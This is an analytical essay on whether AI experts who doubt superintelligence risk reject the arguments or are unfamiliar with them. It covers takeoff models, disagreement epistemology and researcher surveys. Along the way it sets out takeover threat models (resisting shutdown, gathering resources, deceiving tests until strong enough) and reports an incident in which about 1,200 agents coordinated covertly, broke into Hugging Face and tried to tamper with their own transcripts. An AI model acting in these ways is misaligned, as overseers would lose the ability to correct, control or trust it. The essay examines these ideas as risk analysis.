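# Do experts who doubt the dangers of superintelligence disagree with the arguments, or not know them?

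## The case for rapid takeoff and existential risk, and two explanations of expert doubt

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. For sixty years, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it could follow human-level AI within months or a few years, which people in the field call a rapid takeoff. Many of them add that it could bring an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. AI experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who treats it as effectively zero.

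Some people who worry think that most doubters have never examined the case. Many doubters reply that they have, or that what they know of it is enough to reject it. To judge between them one needs the case itself, in pieces small enough that an expert can grant one and refuse another:

1. AI can exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.
2. AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement, so that the passage from human level to superintelligence takes months or a few years. (Takeoff)
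3. A very capable system can have almost any goal, and its designers will find it hard to specify the goals they intend and to instil them. (Danger)
4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to resist shutdown and to gain resources. (Danger)
5. Humans might then lose control to such a system, and might not survive the loss. (Danger)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides its argument at much the same point. In the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, chapters 2 to 5 support the claim that a superintelligence this century is a serious possibility, and chapters 6 to 8 support the claim that it would probably bring the Earth's resources under its control.

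Researchers seldom deny outright that AI could exceed humans. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that he could recall no serious AI researchers publicly calling superhuman AI impossible before a report from the AI100 organisation suggested it was. He asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

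### How AI research could speed itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

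A machine that can design a better successor might not set off an intelligence explosion. It might need enormous resources to make a slight improvement, and the next improvement might be harder. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore asked how much further improvement each improvement produces. He illustrated this with nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. In the first human-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. That figure included a small share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

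For AI, k is only a metaphor, and Yudkowsky described three cases. A k below 1 would mean a "fizzle", in which most search problems demand exponentially more computing for a linear gain, so the returns on reinvestment dwindle. A k slightly above 1 would mean "combustion", in which AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially and gradually raises its growth rate. A k well above 1 would mean an intelligence explosion. He argues for this last case on the grounds that humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or buy more hardware.

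Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) state the takeoff argument in its current form in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe a loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years.

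They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that fills a human researcher's working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

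More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour contributes, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

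Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose figures Chan and colleagues use, studied the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

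These estimates are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals for r extend well below 1, where there is no explosion. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to research labour may have come from bigger computers, in which case r is lower than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and this omission tends to make them too low.

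The equation leaves out three further obstacles. First, experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that the loop fails if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Second, some tasks may be hard to automate. Third, training a frontier model can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they judge that current productivity gains are approaching the threshold for an explosion but are still below it. One of their reasons for urgency is Anthropic's report that the share of its own research and development that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

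An expert can understand these arguments and still not expect an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, several of whom had published on the subject. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about its timing. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

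### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

A rapid takeoff need not be a disaster. Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote that an AI's rise to great power would be good or bad depending strictly on its goals. Good was hopeful enough to write that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine (quoted on organism.earth). His most famous sentence calls that machine the last invention humanity need ever make. Yudkowsky ends the quotation there, but the full sentence, quoted in a passage from Bostrom's book on Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The danger premises are reasons to doubt that this condition would be met.

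The case for existential risk begins with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) names and defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. So a philosopher who believes that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them can still accept the thesis, since a machine might plan very well but lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by describing how to build an agent with an arbitrary goal. If a system can work out how many paperclips each action would produce, someone can connect that answer to the system's motors and get an agent that pursues paperclips.

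The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not make any particular goal easy to instil, so the difficulty of instilling good goals needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex in the technical sense that no short program captures them, so a simple instruction such as "make people happy" will omit most of what people care about. Russell argues that the standard method in AI gives a machine a fixed objective, but designers cannot write down everything that matters to them. His example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks by changing what its users like. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend.

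The claim about shutdown and resources is called instrumental convergence. A system with a goal some way in the future can help bring it about if the system still exists then, so it has a reason to keep existing even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. For similar reasons, it would benefit from keeping its present goal intact and acquiring energy, matter and computing power. Bostrom claims only that these means serve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that *many* intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it. Russell concludes that trying to switch off a superintelligence would fail, because the machine will have foreseen the attempt and taken steps against it.

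The remaining step in the argument is the loss of control. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a more immediate route to this outcome. As people withdraw from AI research, they lose both the opportunity and the skill to catch faults, and a misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is good evidence that agents can overstep the limits their operators set, but much weaker evidence about a lasting takeover, which would require a system to hold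 on to power against people trying to take it back. Chan and colleagues place extinction at the extreme end of a range of outcomes.

A person can accept either rapid takeoff or existential risk without accepting the other. Good accepted the intelligence explosion and hoped it would rescue humanity. Russell's article argues for the danger without appealing to an intelligence explosion. A slower takeoff would leave more time to find and correct mistakes, so speed adds to the danger, but a badly specified objective is a problem at any speed.

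### Two explanations of doubt

The unfamiliarity explanation is that experts reject the case because they have not met it, or have met only a weak version. Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, proposes that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". He blames public discussion, which often presents "cartoonish versions" of the worry in the style of the *Terminator* films, and adds that few experts read the technical literature. Following Yampolskiy, he also argues that someone can be very good at building AI without having studied its dangers, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in computer security.

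The rival dissent explanation holds that experts doubt the case because they understand it and reject a premise, an inference or the style of argument. Its defenders mostly make the point by stating their own objections. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote what Russell regards as the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis. Brooks denies that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set for it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans". Russell replies that the machine may understand the problems and have no reason to care. They disagree about a premise, so Brooks could read more of the literature without changing his mind.

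Russell's account of the sceptics does not fit neatly into either explanation. He calls their arguments "denial" and suspects tribalism, the urge to defend one's field against what looks like an attack. Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who was then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed fear of AI to people "not knowing" what a new technology will do to them. Each camp has accused the other of ignorance, so the accusation alone does not show which is right.

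The two explanations predict different things. If unfamiliarity is the main cause of doubt, researchers who know the arguments less well should doubt more, their objections should address claims the arguments don't make, and a fair presentation should persuade many of them. If disagreement is the main cause, well-read sceptics should be easy to find, they should be able to restate the arguments and identify the steps they reject, and another presentation should change few minds. Each explanation can be true of different people, so the dispute is mainly about how many doubters each one fits.

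A single remark rarely shows whether an expert rejects an argument or doesn't know it. Russell quotes LeCun as saying, "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." LeCun may know the argument for instrumental convergence and find it unconvincing, or he may have missed it, since it derives self-preservation from the pursuit of almost any goal and doesn't require an instinct. To find out, one would have to ask him to restate the argument and then say where it fails.

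### Five states behind a sceptical answer

A researcher who ticks "agree" beside the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI could be in any of at least five states of mind.

A researcher who doubts the danger may never have encountered the argument for it. A specialist in computer vision can have a distinguished career without reading about instrumental convergence. In that case, their survey answer reflects a general impression, perhaps of how often today's systems fail.

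Alternatively, the researcher may know only a caricature of the argument. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists responds to a critic who attributed most predictions of doom to a false analogy between human and machine nature. The literature warns against that analogy, and Bostrom's paper opens with a section on avoiding it. Rejecting the film plot is reasonable, but it does not address the five premises.

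A third researcher, also one of Field's respondents, knows the case and rejects a premise. This person wrote that intelligence and autonomy "are orthogonal" and that language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. The respondent uses the literature's own term against it, to argue that a system can be intelligent without having goals of its own, in which case instrumental convergence would not apply.

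Some people accept the reasoning but consider the danger unlikely or distant. Etzioni surveyed experts on when superintelligence would arrive and treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* points out that, by this standard, neither Russell nor Bostrom believes superintelligence is a threat. Low probabilities can also be misread as dismissal. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that AI scientists gave existential catastrophe an average probability of "just 8%", but an aircraft with an 8% chance of crashing would not be allowed to fly.

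Finally, the researcher may distrust long chains of theoretical argument. If each of five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%, though this figure depends on how finely one divides the case, and the danger does not strictly need the takeoff premise. Field draws on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, from a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limiting case of very advanced ones. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a system with bad goals would behave well under testing until it was strong enough to stop pretending. If so, good test results cannot refute the worry, and an engineer who trusts tests above all may count that against the argument without being able to name a false premise.

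A minister or funder who hears only that an expert is sceptical cannot tell which of these states the expert is in, yet they call for different responses. If the expert has never met the argument, or knows only the film version, their answer is little evidence about whether the argument is sound. Nor can the minister assume that the expert would agree after reading it. If the expert rejects a premise, the objection should be judged on its merits, and the expert's training matters more for some premises than for others. A machine-learning researcher has a professional view on whether experiments will run short of computing power, but no special authority on whether a rational being must care about morality. An expert who gives a low estimate or a late date may not dispute the argument at all, and the minister must then decide how much precaution an 8% risk or a thirty-year horizon warrants.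 On dates, Russell replies that nobody who detected an asteroid due in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. Distrust of theory is harder to weigh, because it rests on the record of such reasoning in general. The World Economic Forum article cautions that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems and that their record at predicting AI progress is mixed at best, which applies to worried and unworried experts alike.

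## When an expert's disagreement counts as evidence

A minister who hears that an AI expert rejects the case for existential risk has to decide how far to move towards that expert's opinion. Philosophers mostly study a simpler problem, in which two equally able and equally well-informed people disagree. Few disputes about superintelligence meet those conditions, but the simpler problem shows how much the right response to disagreement depends on whether both people have seen the same evidence.

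### Peers, and people who have not seen the evidence

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts people as "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in intelligence, thoughtfulness, freedom from bias and similar virtues. If most AI experts who doubt the dangers of superintelligence do so because they don't know the arguments, they are not the epistemic peers of people who know them, however clever they are.

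Someone's opinion can be worth very little if they lack evidence that you have. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines that he vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast, but a friend thinks it moderately likely that he had cereal. He has no reason to revise his belief, because she doesn't have his memory of the meal. If she had more evidence than he did, he should move towards her view.

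Disagreement is hardest to weigh when it comes from a peer, someone equally likely to be right. Christensen imagines that he and a friend each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and he gets $43 while she gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks he should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. He draws the same lesson from two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

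Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes a similar view and extends it to people who are not peers. He says you should defer entirely to some advisers, whom he calls gurus, and ignore others, whom he calls fools. For everyone in between, he proposes estimating in advance how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed, and then having that much confidence in your view once you do disagree.

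Kelly disagrees, arguing that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may keep their belief even when a peer strongly dissents. What matters is which of them weighed the evidence better this time, and one peer can do better than the other in a given case, just as equally skilled chess players don't always draw. He also suspects that moving towards a peer counts the same evidence twice. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly, but an insurer who could observe exactly how recklessly one teenager drives would learn nothing more from his age. Similarly, once I have all the evidence behind your belief, your believing it may give me no further evidence. Kelly does not think this argument is decisive. In a later paper, *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), he holds that the right response depends on all the evidence one has, including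 other people's opinions, but he still denies that peers should automatically split the difference.

The restaurant case is persuasive largely because the two friends have a long record of right and wrong answers. Nobody has such a record on superintelligence, so it is hard to establish that two people are peers on it.

Both sides of this quarrel agree that if someone has evidence I lack, I should give their belief considerable weight, because it serves as a proxy for that evidence. This matters more to the minister than the quarrel does, because a minister who has read nothing about AI lacks evidence that almost any expert has. But an expert's belief is a proxy only for what the expert has considered. A computer-vision specialist's doubt may be evidence about neural networks and still not be evidence about an argument the specialist has never encountered.

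Kelly would dismiss a disagreement if the other people were unfamiliar with evidence he had, provided that seeing it would change their minds. So someone who dismisses a sceptic as unfamiliar with the literature is predicting that reading it would change the sceptic's mind. If it wouldn't, the gap in the sceptic's reading doesn't explain the disagreement.

Each person may also lack evidence that the other has. In the breakfast case one person has all the evidence, but a worried philosopher may know the arguments about goals and not how companies train their models, while a sceptical engineer knows the training and not the arguments. Even if they shared everything they know, they could still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior probabilities and their opinions are common knowledge between them.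 But as Kelly points out, sharing priors amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show, and an engineer who trusts tests and a philosopher who trusts reasoning about limiting cases haven't agreed on that.

A sceptic who knows there is a literature they haven't read is like a student who finds B. F. Skinner's behaviourism convincing, then hears that Noam Chomsky attacked it and that some psychologists and linguists found the attack persuasive. Even though the student doesn't know what Chomsky wrote, it seems wrong for them to stay as confident as before. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has argued that awareness of such unpossessed evidence can threaten the rationality of a belief. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, thinks that philosophers who take this view have misread the thought experiments they rely on, which Gilbert Harman devised in 1973. On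 Goldberg's reading, evidence that a person doesn't have can prevent a belief from being knowledge while leaving it justified.

A sceptic can also reply that nobody can read everything. An astronomer may reject astrology without reading any of its large literature, because what she knows about planets is enough. A machine-learning researcher can reject the case for existential risk without reading it if something they know rules out one of its premises, but not just because they are confident.

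### What experts would think if they had the argument

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead (2013) proposes that people with unusual views should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. Trustworthy people are those who succeed by widely accepted standards, such as academic achievement, and not only by one's own. Under this rule, someone worried about superintelligence may disagree with most experts, but only if those experts would be persuaded by the argument once they saw it.

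This rule could excuse almost any belief, since it is easy to imagine other people being persuaded. As a safeguard, Beckstead proposes actually trying to persuade them, which he distinguishes from beating them in an argument. The world's cleverest creationist would easily beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could beat him just as easily if he argued for creationism. An advocate of AI risk who leaves sceptics unable to answer but does not change their minds has not passed this test.

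Beckstead admits that the test works badly on subjects where people won't consider arguments carefully, such as religion and politics. One commenter claimed the same of AI, because leading AI researchers are "exceedingly poorly motivated" to find good answers about making AI safe. The commenter also imagined finding better judges by consulting only physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Beckstead objected that people should choose a criterion for good judges that many would accept, and choose it before seeing which answer it produces. His objection seems right, and it applies to AI researchers too. It is circular to discount experts because they disagree about AI risk and then cite their disagreement as proof of poor motivation.

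Another exchange in the comments on Beckstead's post sets out what it takes to overrule a body of experts. A reader listed the things one would have to believe, in some combination, to be almost certain of the many-worlds interpretation when many great physicists are not:

- most of them were unaware of the argument;
- most of them had no comparably strong arguments of their own;
- one is vastly more rational than they are.

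The unfamiliarity explanation is that experts doubt the dangers of superintelligence because they don't know the arguments for them. This is more modest than claiming that worried people are more rational than the experts, since someone can know an argument that others don't without being any cleverer. It is also easier to check, because one can ask experts what they have read. But it cannot by itself justify overruling them, because they may know arguments that worried people haven't met either.

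### Which experts, and on which premise

Most people who have to act on expert opinion cannot judge the arguments themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: how each expert argues and responds to the other, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings by people qualified to judge them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

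All five are hard to apply to superintelligence. No expert has a record of predicting what superintelligent machines do. Credentials are a better guide, but only to expertise in the field they were earned in, and the case for existential risk draws on several fields.

Machine-learning researchers know most about how training shapes a system's behaviour and which parts of their work a machine could take over, so their opinions bear on takeoff and on how hard it is to instil a goal. Economists can judge whether research yields diminishing returns, because they have studied this in many industries, but they may not know which experiments a language model can run unaided. Philosophers can assess the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, but they have no special knowledge of whether a trained neural network has goals in the relevant sense.

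Superforecasters are generalists with top records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and they are practised at turning scattered evidence into a probability. But their records come from questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, and the arrival of superintelligence is not one of those. This limit is not a strong reason to trust specialists' forecasts instead. Armstrong (1981), in *How Expert Are the Experts?*, reviewed studies of forecasting in fields such as economics and finance, and doubted that expertise beyond a minimal level improves a forecast.

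An expert can refute an argument by showing that one premise it needs is false, even if they know nothing about the others. To endorse the whole argument, the same expert would have to make judgements in fields where they are a layperson. A sceptic can therefore have a narrower education than a believer and still be right. But showing that a rapid takeoff is unlikely, for example, would not refute the case for danger, because the danger does not strictly depend on one.

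Anyone who judges the whole case for the dangers of superintelligence passes judgement on matters outside their own field, which Ballantyne (2019) warns against in *Epistemic Trespassing*. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted vitamin C as a remedy. Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is widespread in an age of interdisciplinary research, and that recognising this should make people more modest. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers often have the skills and evidence they need, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, and must take the existing debate very seriously. Both camps can fail this demanding standard, as when an engineer dismisses instrumental convergence without looking up what its defenders claim, or a philosopher predicts the behaviour of neural networks without asking the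 people who train them.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, objected to Ballantyne in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who decides where a field begins and ends. If the people who have written most about AI risk count as the experts on it, a computer scientist who disagrees with them becomes a trespasser by definition. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a discussion on the effective altruism movement's forum, compared deferring to these people to deferring to doom prophets about the date of the apocalypse because they have spent the most time on it. The comparison is unfair because people can inspect and criticise the arguments about AI risk, but it does show that time spent on a question is not enough to justify deference. People who found the case unconvincing at the start also had little reason to spend years on it.

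### How much one rejection is worth

Wei Dai, another commenter on Beckstead's post, gave the example of Blu-ray discs. Film studios favoured the format partly because of a copy-protection system that, according to one analyst, would take ten years to crack. Someone broke it within a month of the first protected discs coming out. Dai guessed that most cryptographers had privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the consultants who assessed this one either had no reason to say so or were overconfident. He concluded that the buyers should have asked whether those consultants would have told them if the system were weak.

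The same question applies to AI experts: would this person reject the case even if it were sound? A simple model makes it precise. Call the case sound if its premises are true and the danger is serious. Four quantities then matter:

- f is the share of experts who have examined the case;
- u is the chance that an expert who has not examined it rejects it, whether or not it is sound;
- r1 is the chance that an expert who has examined it rejects it if it is sound;
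- r0 is the chance that an expert who has examined it rejects it if it is not sound.

The evidence in one rejection is its likelihood ratio, the probability of hearing it if the case is sound divided by the probability of hearing it if the case is not:

LR = [f·r1 + (1 − f)·u] / [f·r0 + (1 − f)·u]

We multiply the odds that the case is sound by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller ratio lowers them.

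Suppose that experts who haven't examined the case reject it 80% of the time (u = 0.8), and that those who have examined it reject it 30% of the time if it is sound (r1 = 0.3) and 80% of the time if it isn't (r0 = 0.8). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If only a fifth of experts have examined the case, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70, the bottom is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.80, and the ratio is 0.875. A minister who began at 50% should drop to about 47%. If every expert has examined it, the ratio is 0.375 and the minister should drop to about 27%.

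Ten rejections would be far stronger evidence if they were independent, because the minister could then raise the ratio to the tenth power. The table gives the chance that the case is sound, assuming the minister starts at 50%.

| What the minister hears | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 47% | 41% | 27% |
| Ten independent rejections | 21% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| Ten rejections, with a 10% chance that all ten repeat a single judgement | 35% | 24% | 15% |

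Even if four in five experts have never looked at the case, so that each rejection is only weak evidence, ten independent rejections would together lower the minister's estimate from 50% to 21%. So a worried person cannot dismiss a large number of sceptics who reached their views independently merely by showing that most of them don't know the arguments.

Expert opinions on AI are not independent, because researchers train in the same departments, read the same news stories and hear the same remarks from eminent colleagues. Goldman describes the extreme case, in which a follower believes whatever a guru believes, whether or not it is true. Even a thousand such followers would add no evidence to the guru's opinion.

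The last row of the table shows that even a small chance of copying matters. If the case is sound and all ten experts have examined it separately, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. A one-in-ten chance that they are all repeating one person's view is a much better explanation of their unanimity. The minister therefore ends up with a 15% probability that the case is sound, whereas independent judgements would have brought it close to zero. Agreement among ten worried researchers is likewise weaker evidence if they learned the arguments from the same few essays.

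Hearing only from doubters would also mislead the minister. With f at 0.2, an expert's acceptance of the case has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so one acceptance cancels about three rejections. Under the model, 70% of experts will reject the case if it is sound and 80% if it is not, so a large survey in which 70% rejected it would count slightly in its favour. When few people have examined an argument, we should expect most to reject it whether or not it is sound.

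### Does an unfamiliar expert's rejection carry no information?

In the model, experts who haven't examined the case reject it equally often whether or not it is sound. This assumption favours the worried side and is probably too strong. A machine-learning researcher who has never read Bostrom may still have spent years watching systems fail to generalise or experiments wait for computing power. If those observations bear on whether AI could take over research, the researcher's doubts should depend a little on whether that premise is true, even if they have never heard the argument that uses it.

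To allow for this, suppose that unfamiliar experts reject the case 70% of the time if it is sound and 80% of the time if it is not. With f still at 0.2, the ratio for one rejection falls from 0.875 to 0.775. Ten independent rejections would then lower the minister's probability that the case is sound from 50% to 7%, compared with 21% before. The ten-point difference in unfamiliar experts' rejection rates has this much effect because there are so many of them.

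Beckstead gives a reason to take such inarticulate knowledge seriously. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but did not consider this part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children needed, so the practice was good even though the villagers explained it wrongly. An expert might likewise be right to doubt an intelligence explosion but give a poor reason for doubting it.

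The villagers, however, could see which children recovered. People gain this kind of practical knowledge by acting and finding out whether it worked. Machine-learning researchers get that feedback every day on today's systems, but none of them has had any on a superintelligence. Beckstead himself expects people to try harder to be accurate when accuracy serves their present interests than when the rewards and penalties are far off. The doubt of an expert who doesn't know the arguments is therefore some evidence about whether current methods will soon automate research, but much weaker evidence about whether a system cleverer than its makers would let them switch it off.

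Another assumption in the model is that examining the case makes people better at judging it. If experts who know the arguments well reject them 60% of the time when they are sound and 70% of the time when they are not, one rejection has a ratio of 0.86. That is about as weak as a rejection in the earlier example, where only a fifth of the experts had examined the case. Armstrong's doubts about expert forecasters suggest that this could happen. Familiarity with the arguments makes an expert's opinion stronger evidence only if careful thought helps to answer the question.

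### Four predictions

If unfamiliarity is the main reason experts doubt the case, four things should be true. These predictions concern why experts doubt the case, and confirming them would not show that it is sound, because an argument can be persuasive and wrong. If experts who examined the case accepted it 70% of the time whether or not it was sound, many sceptics would change their minds on reading it, but their new opinion would not be evidence of whether it was sound.

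1. **Sceptics know the case less well than worried experts do.** In the first example, with a fifth of experts familiar and a sound case, only 9% of those who reject it would have examined it, compared with 47% of those who accept it. A gap of this kind could also arise because people who are already worried choose to read about the subject. A gap close to zero would be hard to reconcile with the unfamiliarity explanation.

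2. **Exposure moves sceptics.** On the same numbers, rejection should fall from 80% to 30% among experts who go from not having examined the case to having examined it properly. A ten-minute summary might achieve only part of this, so a small effect from a short text would not refute the prediction. If sceptics read at length, restated the arguments correctly and kept their original opinions, it would fail.

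3. **Familiar people converge.** If ignorance is what divides experts, those who know the arguments should agree with one another more closely than other experts do, and they should agree that the danger is serious. Philosophy gives some reason to expect otherwise. As Kelly notes, philosophers who disagree about free will typically know all the same arguments, and neither side imagines that it has a secret one that would win the other over. Even the model's r1 of 0.3 leaves three in ten well-read experts unconvinced by a sound case, and dissent on that scale would need an explanation other than unfamiliarity.

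4. **Sceptics' objections miss the argument.** Most sceptics should attack something like the film version of the case, and few should deny a premise or an inference that it really uses. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide, though. Beckstead quotes the writer Jonah Sinick, who warns that capable people often hold a belief for many weak reasons and mention only one when someone asks. An expert who offers a bad objection in an interview may have a better one that the interviewer never hears.

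## What surveys of AI researchers show about their views

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has gathered the largest body of evidence on how many experts doubt the dangers of superintelligence and how strongly. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, writing to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading venues, whether or not they have shown any interest in the dangers of AI.

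### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which was run in 2023, covered six venues and received 2,778 replies. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that survey, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which the researchers analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The newest answers were 21 months old when they were published, and they predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

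| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task | Chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

For the last three surveys, the final column comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers give very high numbers.

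The median answer rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of respondents say 10% or more, and 51% did in 2024. AI Impacts asks the extinction question in three versions, and the mean across all three rose only from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

The spread of answers matters more here than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that in the December 2024 survey about a quarter of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

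The number of doubters depends on how doubt is defined. Roughly a quarter of respondents treat the risk as close to zero, as LeCun does, and about half put it below 10%. Optimists do not necessarily dismiss the risk. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

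### Views on an intelligence explosion and on the danger premises

AI Impacts also asked some respondents to read a two-sentence version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years, and to say how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the typical respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

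Researchers are more doubtful about a rapid takeoff to superintelligence, which is a stronger claim. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines already outperform humans at every task, and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later. The median estimate was 10% in all three surveys. The median estimate for thirty years later was 60% in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Most researchers thus expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI eventually, but not quickly.

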